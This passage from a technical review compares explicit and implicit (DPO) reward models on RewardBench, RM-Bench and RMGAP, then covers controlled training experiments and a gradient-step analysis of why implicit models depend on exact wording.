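All of SOLAR's drops are significant, but none of Tülu's are. SOLAR's two largest drops come from length and formatting, which fits its results on RM-Bench, where it was less accurate when the correct answer had the more elaborate style. Neither policy is unusually sensitive to synonyms, which is somewhat surprising because their scores depend on the probabilities of exact words. However, two policies are too few to support a general conclusion.

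A reward model's confidence can also be stable even when its judgment is poor. Zang and colleagues describe reward models as robust on math and code, where few lost much confidence. On RM-Bench, though, most models are only slightly better than chance in these domains, and a model that barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones has little confidence to begin with, so it can't lose much.

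Another difficulty in comparing confidence between the two types of model is that an implicit model's confidence depends on beta. Suppose a change to the text cuts the difference between two log-ratios from 30 to 15. With a beta of 0.1, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. With a beta of 1, it stays at almost exactly 1.

### RMGAP: choosing the style that fits the request

RewardBench and RM-Bench mostly assume that one response is better for everyone. RMGAP tests whether a reward model can adapt its ranking to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li built it from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety:

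1. They describe style along five dimensions (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels, and choose four combinations per task that are far apart.
2. Language models from a pool of seven write a response in each of the four styles.
3. A model sees all four responses and writes a prompt for each one, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice.
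4. Language models paraphrase each prompt twice, giving twelve prompts per task and 13,164 in all.

One task asks for a definition of armed robbery, with a terse, formal response for someone drafting legal documents and a long, casual one for someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. The prompts describe the situation without naming the style. For math and code, automatic checks confirm that the answers are correct, so the responses differ in how well they suit the request. Two language models reviewed the quality of the data, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20%.

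A scorer that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

| Scorer | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.01 | 25.15 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.38 | 31.07 |
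| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit | 54.48 | 29.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Endogenous reward | 61.30 | 37.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Generative judge | 66.81 | 43.82 |

The two Tülu 3 models give the closest comparison of explicit and implicit scoring in RMGAP. The explicit model leads by 7.3 points on pairs and 8.2 points on best-of-4. It leads on pairs in every domain, by 5.2 points in reasoning to 8.9 in safety. With more than 13,000 prompts, the overall pairwise lead is far too large to be sampling error. Zhou and Li take this lead as evidence that a reward head is more effective than an implicit score. The two models share a backbone, but their training pairs and settings may have differed.

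A model with a reward head can also do poorly. RM-Mistral-7B ranked above every DPO policy in RewardBench's 2024 table, but here it does no better than a scorer that ignores the prompt.

Consistency, measured with the paraphrases, is the share of cases where a model ranks all four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a request. Random orders would all agree only once in 576 cases. The two DPO policies reach 58.8% and 55.9%, more than several explicit models. The explicit Tülu model is more consistent than its DPO counterpart, but by less than 5 points. High consistency with low accuracy would be expected if scores barely depended on the prompt, since a scorer that ignored it completely would be 100% consistent.

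This may also explain why the endogenous reward, which Li helped to propose, beats both DPO policies by about 6 points or more without any preference training. The same Qwen model does even better as a generative judge.

RMGAP largely tests how well a response fits its prompt, and a model already learns a good deal about that from ordinary next-token training. Suppose the legal request raises the log-probability of the terse definition by 15 compared with the workshop request, under both the policy and the reference model. The raw log-probability then reflects the better fit, but the log-ratio is the same for both requests. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability helped on RewardBench by removing its preference for short and common text, but it also removes its information about how well the response fits the request. A simple test of this explanation would be to score the DPO policies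 without their reference models, using the same discount, but Zhou and Li do not report one.

Language models wrote all the prompts and responses in RMGAP, all in English. Requests written by people may show the desired style less clearly, which could lower every score in the table. Unlike RewardBench's safety section, RMGAP's contains only harmless requests and excludes refusals, so the DPO policies' low scores on it don't measure whether they recognize dangerous content.

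### DPO policies in newer rankings

Nine of the top 20 open models in RewardBench's 2024 ranking were DPO policies. RM-Bench's top 20, from later that year, included two. Malik and colleagues' 2025 table of leading models on RewardBench 2 lists 21 explicit reward models and generative judges and no DPO policies. Two of the 24 scorers in RMGAP are DPO policies, but they date from 2023 and 2024.

A table of leading models doesn't show whether newer DPO policies are missing because they would score poorly or because nobody submitted them. Developers of explicit reward models have kept improving their preference data with these benchmarks in mind, while developers who release DPO policies mainly want good chat models. The newest rankings are therefore little help in judging how well a current DPO policy's log-ratio would score answers.

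## Experiments that hold the data and starting model fixed

Most benchmark rankings compare models that differ in training data and starting model as well as in scoring method. To isolate the scoring method, several researchers have trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model on the same preference pairs. They agree that explicit models are usually more accurate on unfamiliar responses to familiar kinds of prompts. Their results differ on test pairs that resemble the training data, and differ even more on math and code. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, the explicit model led on math and code by 11 points in one study, while the implicit models led by 15 in another.

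### Accuracy on other preference datasets

Lin and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained both types of reward model on one of three datasets. UltraFeedback contains answers from several language models, with GPT-4 choosing the better one. Arena contains Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The in-distribution test used held-out pairs from the training dataset. The out-of-distribution test used the other two datasets plus Nectar, WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

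The researchers tuned the two types of model separately, using the Gemma models on UltraFeedback, and reused the best settings everywhere else. The explicit models did best with one pass through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the implicit models with two passes, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.03. The accuracies below are averages over three random seeds.

| Starting model | Training data | Explicit, in-distribution | Implicit, in-distribution | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, other datasets |
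|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
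| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

Implicit and explicit reward models perform about equally well in-distribution. The explicit model won 52% of these comparisons (consistent with 14 of the 27 runs), and both types averaged just under 77%. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the time. Even where the implicit model was ahead in-distribution, as with Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, it fell behind on the other datasets.

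The implicit models' deficit is modest, averaging 2.8 points across the nine rows, close to the 3 points that Lin and colleagues report across all their experiments. On other datasets, the explicit models scored about 10 points lower and the implicit models about 13 points lower, so most of the drop did not come from the scoring method.

The largest deficit they report is 7 points, but their accuracy tables for these preference datasets have no gap above 5. The 7-point figure presumably comes from a result they show only in a chart.

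Results on single test sets are more mixed than the averages. Gemma-2B's implicit model trained on UltraFeedback trailed the explicit model on all five other datasets, by 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 4.9 on WebGPT. Trained on Arena, it was slightly ahead on UltraFeedback and Nectar. Trained on HH-RLHF, it was 1.3 points ahead on summaries but 5.0 behind on Nectar. The explicit model scored higher in 11 of these 15 comparisons. Averaging these results gives deficits of 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points for the three training sets, smaller than the 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6 in the table above. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

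### Changing the prompts, the responses or only the wording

Switching from one preference dataset to another changes the topics, the source of the responses and often the labelers. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. To test a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles; the same labelers had compared both sets of summaries. To test a response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but collected new responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from a version of Llama 3 8B tuned with iterative DPO. GPT-4 labeled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's procedure.

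The implicit model was less accurate in both tests. The prompt shift also changes the responses, since a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post. The response shift is closer to how people use reward models, because a policy's responses change as it trains.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) also tested reward models on newly generated responses, but with preferences they knew exactly. They trained a "golden" reward model from Mistral-7B-Instruct, relabeled HH-RLHF with it and treated its scores as the truth. Both types of reward model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, and used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. For each test prompt, the reward models had to pick the best and the worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses.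 The explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses.

The explicit model's preference probabilities on validation pairs were also closer to the true ones. That result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues' formula for the implicit probability here omits beta. If their calculation omitted it too, the implicit probabilities would be far too close to 0 or 1. Omitting beta doesn't change which response scores highest, so the selection result isn't affected. But the golden model is presumably an explicit reward model itself, so its judgments may be easier for another explicit model to reproduce than human judgments would be.

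Unlike these tests, one by Razin and colleagues changes only the wording of the test responses, keeping their meaning and original labels. They trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three seeds per model give 18 comparisons on each test set. GPT-4.1 paraphrased both responses in each of 200 test pairs, sharing as few words with the original as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine.

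In the table, accuracies within one point of each other count as ties, so the wins don't always add up to 18.

| UltraFeedback test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 18 | 0 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 18 | 0 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 13 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 16 | 0 |

Explicit models average 66.5% accuracy over the three altered versions, which Razin and colleagues call token-level shifts, and implicit models average 60.2%. The researchers conclude that implicit models are less robust to such shifts. The implicit models are certainly less accurate, but rewording did not widen the gap. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both types by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit models, perhaps in part because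 the implicit models were less accurate to begin with.

Razin and colleagues explain this by treating the original test pairs as already a mild token-level shift. Those pairs come from the same kinds of conversation as the training pairs but use different words, and the team theorizes that implicit models depend more on the exact words than explicit models do. This is plausible, but it makes the gap on the original pairs the strongest evidence in the table, and Lin and colleagues found almost no gap there.

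### Math and code

A domain shift changes the kind of task. Razin and colleagues tested the chat-trained models on math and code from RewardBench and on RewardMATH, a separate dataset of math solutions. They also trained new models on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs and gave them the same tests.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on math | Implicit, trained on math |
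|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the implicit models average 72.0% on the three test sets and the explicit models average 62.1%. Most of this lead comes from RewardBench math, where the explicit models score close to chance. The two types score the same on RewardMATH.

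Training on math reverses the result on RewardBench math. The explicit models rise to 98.8%, higher than on held-out pairs from their own training set, while the implicit models fall to 51.5%. Implicit models trained on math solutions therefore judged these math solutions less accurately than those trained on chat. Razin and colleagues classify this test as a token-level shift and take the result as support for their theory. However, scores that range from chance to nearly perfect probably reflect an easily recognized difference between the correct and incorrect solutions, such as their format, more than an ability to check the math. If so, the result shows which type of model learned a useful cue from the training data, and it comes from a single test set.

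The other tests of the math-trained models are less informative. Under domain shift, explicit models average 50.5% accuracy and implicit models 51.7% across five test sets, but four of those sets are versions of UltraFeedback, on which both types score below 50%. The fifth is code, on which the implicit models lead by almost 14 points.

Razin and colleagues also trained generative judges from the same models and data. After chat training, the judges' average accuracy was 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs, 66.6% on the reworded ones and 61.6% on math and code, each close to the explicit models' accuracy. The implicit models' lead on math and code is therefore not due to a peculiarity of the reward head.

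Lin and colleagues ran RewardBench on their Gemma-2B models, without the older test sets:

| Training data | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| Arena | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
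| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |

The explicit model has the higher average with two of the three training sets. With the third, Arena, the implicit model has the higher average, leading by 11.6 points on reasoning and by 6.2 and 1.6 on the two chat sections. Lin and colleagues were surprised by this result and suggest that the implicit model benefits because two of the four sections are chat, but reasoning contributes more to its lead than both chat sections together.

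The training data matters more here than the type of reward model. Training on HH-RLHF instead of Arena roughly doubles the safety score of both types, probably because HH-RLHF contains comparisons about harmlessness. All six models score below 50% on Chat Hard.

### Where the results conflict

Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models scored 10.6 points higher than implicit ones on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and scored higher in all 18 comparisons. In the corresponding comparisons by Lin and colleagues, explicit models led by 2.7 points for Gemma-2B and 2.6 for Gemma-7B, and the two types tied for Mistral-7B.

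The studies disagree more about math and code. With the two weighted equally, as in RewardBench's reasoning score, the chat-trained models of Razin and colleagues average about 63% with explicit scoring and 78% with implicit scoring. The UltraFeedback models of Lin and colleagues score 83.0% with explicit scoring and 71.7% with implicit scoring. Most of the difference between the studies is in the explicit scores, which are 20 points apart, compared with about 7 points for the implicit scores.

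Random variation is unlikely to explain either conflict. With 200 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points from the random selection of pairs. The standard deviations that Razin and colleagues report don't include this error, because they only measure variation between seeds. Still, it is too small to turn an 11-point lead for one type into a 15-point lead for the other.

The two studies differ in many of their settings:

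| Setting | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ explicit, 1 × 10⁻⁶ implicit | 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both |
| Beta | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Starting models | First-generation Gemma, Mistral | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 |
| Test pairs | RewardBench and six preference datasets | Samples of 200, with a limit of 512 tokens for each prompt and response |

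The number 100,000 comes from Lin and colleagues' estimate of training time, but their list of datasets has 340,000 pairs for UltraFeedback. With either number, they trained on at least fifty times as much data.

### Which differences could account for the conflicts

Beta and the learning rate are the easiest explanations to rule out. Razin and colleagues repeated the chat experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same pattern with higher and lower values of both. In Lin and colleagues' tuning runs for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, the implicit model's accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% across twelve combinations of training passes, learning rate and beta. The explicit model's ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% across six combinations. Changing beta from 0.03 to 0.1 never moved the implicit model's accuracy by more than 1.3 points. The worst implicit setting was only 3.3 points below the best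 explicit one, so poor tuning would not produce a 10-point gap, at least with that much data.

The amount of data is a more likely explanation for the in-distribution gap. With 2,000 pairs, the explicit models of Razin and colleagues reach 75.2% accuracy, not far below the 77.5 to 82.5% that Lin and colleagues obtained with far more pairs. The implicit models reach 64.6% with 2,000 pairs and 74.8 to 81.7% with the larger set. The starting models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that implicit models need more pairs to become as accurate as explicit ones.

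Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that, with high probability, the error of a fitted preference model is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of preference functions that the model can represent, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. An implicit model scores responses through a layer with a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, while an explicit model's head is a single vector, so they argue that the implicit model can represent more functions. The disadvantage would then shrink as $n$ grows. This is only an upper bound, though, and it assumes a finite set of functions that includes the true one. It doesn't prove that implicit models learn more slowly.

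When they flipped the preference labels at random, making them meaningless, the implicit model memorized them completely, while an explicit model with the same backbone and training settings stayed at chance. An implicit model can apparently fit a training set through details unrelated to quality, and this risk is greater when the set is small and the model trains on it several times.

Razin and colleagues trained their models this way. By the end of chat training, the average loss was below 0.04 for both the implicit and explicit models, and both ordered more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. A loss of 0.04 requires an average reward margin of at least 3.2. At a beta of 0.01, that means a difference of 320 between the log-ratios of the two responses, or about 0.4 per token if each response has 400 tokens. The implicit models had moved very far from the reference model to fit only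 2,000 pairs. Heavy training can't be the whole explanation, because the explicit models fit the same pairs equally well without losing as much accuracy on new ones. But it may have exposed a weakness in the implicit models that two passes over a large dataset would not.

The amount of data may also help to explain the results on math and code. Arranged by training set, RewardBench reasoning scores from the two studies look like this:

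| Training data | Pairs | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback sample (Razin and colleagues) | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
| Arena (Lin and colleagues) | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 11.6 |
| HH-RLHF (Lin and colleagues) | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 | −5.4 |
| UltraFeedback (Lin and colleagues) | About 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 | −11.2 |

The implicit models do better than the explicit ones after training on the two small sets and worse after training on the two large ones. This is possibly because the full UltraFeedback dataset, which draws its prompts from many sources, may include enough technical questions for an explicit model to learn how good solutions differ from bad ones. A random sample of 2,000 pairs would contain few such questions. The implicit model would start with an advantage, because a bug or a wrong step is often improbable text, but would gain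 less from further training. Four results are too few to establish this explanation, especially since the training sets also differ in content and labelers.

Liu and colleagues' comparison on RM-Bench only partly fits this account. Their implicit model trained on Arena data scored higher than the explicit one, as in the table, but so did their implicit model trained on HH-RLHF. A direct test would be to train explicit and implicit models from one language model on increasingly large samples of UltraFeedback, but none of these studies reports such an experiment.

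The starting models could also matter. Lin and colleagues used Gemma-2B for RewardBench, while the six models of Razin and colleagues include Gemma-2-2B, which is from a later generation. Newer models have usually seen more math and code before preference training, which might help an implicit scorer more than an explicit one. But a stronger starting model would not explain why the chat-trained explicit models of Razin and colleagues do much worse on math than the older Gemma-2B.

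Model size has no clear effect in these results. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the implicit models' average deficit on other preference datasets is 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B. The largest model in any of the three studies has 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the two types of reward model compare at the sizes of current frontier models.

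## Why implicit models depend more on exact wording

Explicit and implicit reward models can fit the same training pairs equally well and still rank new responses differently. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training data. In an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the network's representation of the new response is to those of the training responses. In an implicit model, it also depends on which tokens the responses share, so a paraphrase of a chosen response can lose reward. This explanation fits a small experiment with hand-written answers very well but fits ordinary text less closely, and it does not explain why implicit models sometimes do better on math and code.

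### One training step on an explicit model

Suppose a model takes one step of gradient descent on a preference pair with prompt $x$, chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$. The step changes the weights slightly, so it also changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ to some other prompt $\bar x$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) \approx -\eta\, \big\langle \nabla r(\bar x, \bar y),\; \nabla \ell(x, y^+, y^-) \big\rangle,$$

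where $\ell$ is the loss on the pair and $\nabla$ lists the slopes with respect to all the weights. The new response gains reward if the weight changes that lower the loss also happen to raise its score.

In a full network, this expression is too complicated to interpret. Razin and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. That layer is the reward head $u$ in an explicit model and the unembedding matrix in an implicit model. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

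For the explicit model, the change in score is then

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle, \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

The factor $g$ is the usual weight on a training pair and is largest for misordered pairs. The inner product is positive if the new response's representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. The words of the responses affect the result only through these representations. If the network represents "certainly" and "yes" similarly, a training step that raises the reward for "yes" will also raise it for "certainly", even if "certainly" never occurs in the training data.

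An explicit model therefore generalizes about as well as its representations allow. These representations come from pretraining and any later tuning. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such representations encode meaning.

### The same step on an implicit model

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and so is each response's contribution to the gradient. Multiplying the two gives a double sum:

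$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \left( \sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|} \sum_{l=1}^{|y^+|} \rho_{k,l}(y^+) \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y^+_{<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k=1}^{|\bar y|} \sum_{l=1}^{|y^-|} \rho_{k,l}(y^-) \big\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y_{<k}}, h_{x, y^-_{<l}} \big\rangle \right).$$

The index $k$ runs over the tokens of the new response and $l$ over the tokens of a training response. Each inner product measures how similar the text before token $k$ is to the text before token $l$. One factor of beta comes from the loss and the other from the score. The reference model's probabilities do not appear because that model is frozen, so its contribution to the score is the same before and after the step.

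Whether a similar context raises or lowers the new score depends on the coefficient $\rho$. For a training response $v$, either chosen or rejected, it is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<l}) \big\rangle.$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context. The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap, by multiplying each vocabulary token's two probabilities and adding up the products. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2.

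As an example, suppose that both contexts predict "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.4 and "Maybe" with 0.1, and that the chosen response continues with "Yes". The overlap is $0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42$. The coefficient for each possible token in the new response is:

| Token in the new response | Match | Its probability in the training context | Probability of "Yes" in the new context | Overlap | Coefficient |
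|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.48 |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | −0.18 |

The coefficient is lowest for "Sure", the most likely alternative to "Yes". To make "Yes" more probable, the step lowers the logits of competing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a word that fits the same position has a relatively high probability.

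According to a slide presentation by Razin and colleagues, the implicit model behaves much like an explicit one when a response's tokens overlap with those of the training response, but can do the opposite when the tokens are distinct. A response that means the same as the chosen one but uses different tokens may therefore lose reward. A similar rewording of the rejected response may gain reward, because the rejected response enters the formula with a minus sign.

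### Training "Yes" over "No"

With one-token responses, the double sum reduces to a single term. The context of the only token is the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses share the representation $h_x$, and most of the terms in the two coefficients cancel:

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x, \bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \langle h_{\bar x}, h_x \rangle \Big( \mathbb{1}[\bar y = y^+] - \mathbb{1}[\bar y = y^-] - \pi(y^+ \mid \bar x) + \pi(y^- \mid \bar x) \Big).$$

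The last two terms are the same for every $\bar y$. Suppose the model takes a step on a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No", and a tester then compares "Sure" with "Nope" on the same prompt. The table uses invented representations, whose first coordinate stands for agreement and second for informality.

| Response | Representation | Change in explicit score | Probability under the policy | Change in implicit score |
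|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| No | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Sure | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Nope | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The two columns of changes have different units ($\eta g$ for the explicit model and $\eta g \beta^2 \lVert h_x \rVert^2$ for the implicit one), so values can only be compared within a column. Both models learn the training pair. The explicit model also learns to prefer "Sure" to "Nope". In the implicit model, both words lose the same small amount, so their order does not change.

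An explicit model takes the response as input, so it scores "Sure" from a representation that reflects the word's meaning. An implicit model has to predict the token, so it scores "Sure" from a representation of the prompt alone. The word only determines which row of the unembedding matrix the model uses, and training on "Yes" and "No" doesn't treat the rows for "Sure" and "Nope" differently.

Changing the prompt is less of a problem for the implicit model. If the representations of two prompts have a positive inner product, learning to prefer "Yes" to "No" on one prompt carries over to the other. Razin and colleagues note that Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved in 2025, under similar conditions, that implicit models can generalize well to new prompts when the responses stay the same. Implicit models also do well on a graph puzzle in which every answer is an ordering of the same ten numbers.

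### Theorem 2

Razin and colleagues generalize the one-token example in their Theorem 2, which makes three main assumptions:

- The hidden representations are fixed, so training changes only the reward head or the unembedding matrix.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- The training data are separable, meaning that some reward head orders all the training pairs correctly and so does some unembedding matrix.

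The learning rate must also be small enough, and the reference model must be the policy that training started from. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never occur as responses in the training set.

Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training set perfectly, with the loss approaching zero. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every point in training, whatever the representations and the initial unembedding matrix. The explicit model eventually orders correctly at least those test pairs that the following vector orders correctly:

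$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training pair.}$$

This vector, the max-margin separator, is the one that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses with the widest possible gap.

The proof treats both kinds of training as logistic regression on different inputs. For the explicit model, the input for a pair is the difference between the two representations. For the implicit model, it is a matrix with $\beta h_x$ in the row of the chosen token, $-\beta h_x$ in the row of the rejected token and zeros elsewhere. A token that is never a training response has a row of zeros in every input, so the gradient never changes its row of the unembedding matrix. The reward margin between two such tokens therefore stays at its initial value of zero. For the explicit model, the proof relies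 on a 2018 theorem by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on separable data converges in direction to $u^*$.

The 50% figure comes from ties, each counted as half a success. The implicit model gives the two unseen responses identical margins over any third response, so it cannot rank one above the other. These ties occur only when both responses are unseen. If one is "Yes" and the other is "Nope", training has changed the row for "Yes", so the implicit model can rank the pair correctly.

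The theorem does not guarantee that the explicit model does well either. If the representations place "Sure" closer to "No" than to "Yes", the explicit model may rank it wrongly with great confidence. Finding out how often that happens in real networks requires experiments.

### Agreeing in other words

To test the theory with longer responses, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They took 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, and wrote the responses by hand. The chosen response always agreed with the statement and the rejected one always disagreed. Each response combined an opening and an ending from the same row of this table:

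| Responses | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Original, agree (chosen) | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is" | "yes" or "sure" |
| Original, disagree (rejected) | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:" | "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrased, agree (chosen) | "My response would be" | "certainly" or "absolutely" |
| Paraphrased, disagree (rejected) | "I lean toward" | "not really" or "nope" |

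The researchers trained the models only on the original responses. They started from four small language models and trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, with three random seeds. The four were Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Training went through the data 50 times and updated every weight, including those that the theory holds fixed.

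| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | Test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

Changing the wording reversed the implicit models' judgments, although new prompts affected neither type of model. Higher and lower learning rates and betas gave similar results. The explicit models' success could also be predicted from the language models' representations before any reward training. The max-margin separator computed from these representations ranked the paraphrased pairs correctly every time in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of the time in the base models.

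An accuracy of 2% is worse than Theorem 2 would predict. A model that had learned nothing about the new wording would score about 50%, so these models must have learned something that makes them favor the wrong response. The double sum allows for this, because longer responses can share some tokens with the training data while differing in others.

The response lists suggest a specific cause, which is the word "My". It opens two of the four original responses that disagree and both of the paraphrases that agree. Consider a training step where the chosen response starts with "A" and the rejected one with "My". At the first position, all the contexts consist of a prompt alone, so the one-token formula applies. The difference between the changes in score for "My" and "I" is

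$$\eta\, g\, \beta^2 \langle h_{\bar x}, h_x \rangle \cdot (-1).$$

When the prompts have similar representations, each such step lowers the probability of the agreeing paraphrase's opening relative to the disagreeing one's. The word "I" also occurs in rejected training responses, but only mid-sentence, where the context is less similar to the start of an answer.

This supports the claim that implicit models rely on specific tokens, but it makes the experiment a harsher test than paraphrasing usually is. Two sentences per side give only four distinct paraphrased pairs, and in all of them the agreeing response starts with a word associated with disagreement in the training data. Razin and colleagues do not report a test with the openings exchanged, which would compare "I lean toward absolutely" with "My response would be nope" and show how much of the reversal comes from that word. Accuracy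 should be high after the exchange if the opening is responsible, but stay low if the negative coefficients for synonyms are.

### Generative judges

A generative judge uses the same unembedding matrix as an implicit model and also turns a token's probability into a score, but it reads the response as part of a question and then predicts "Yes" or "No". If implicit models did poorly only because they use an unembedding matrix instead of a reward head, judges should do poorly too.

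Razin and colleagues extend the one-step analysis to judges trained to answer "Yes" for chosen responses and "No" for rejected ones. Writing $I[x,y]$ for the text that contains the prompt, the response and the question, the change in a new response's score is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{G}} \approx \eta\, \pi(\text{Yes} \mid I[\bar x, \bar y]) \Big( \gamma^+ \big\langle h_{I[\bar x, \bar y]}, h_{I[x,y^+]} \big\rangle + \gamma^- \big\langle h_{I[\bar x, \bar y]}, h_{I[x,y^-]} \big\rangle \Big).$$

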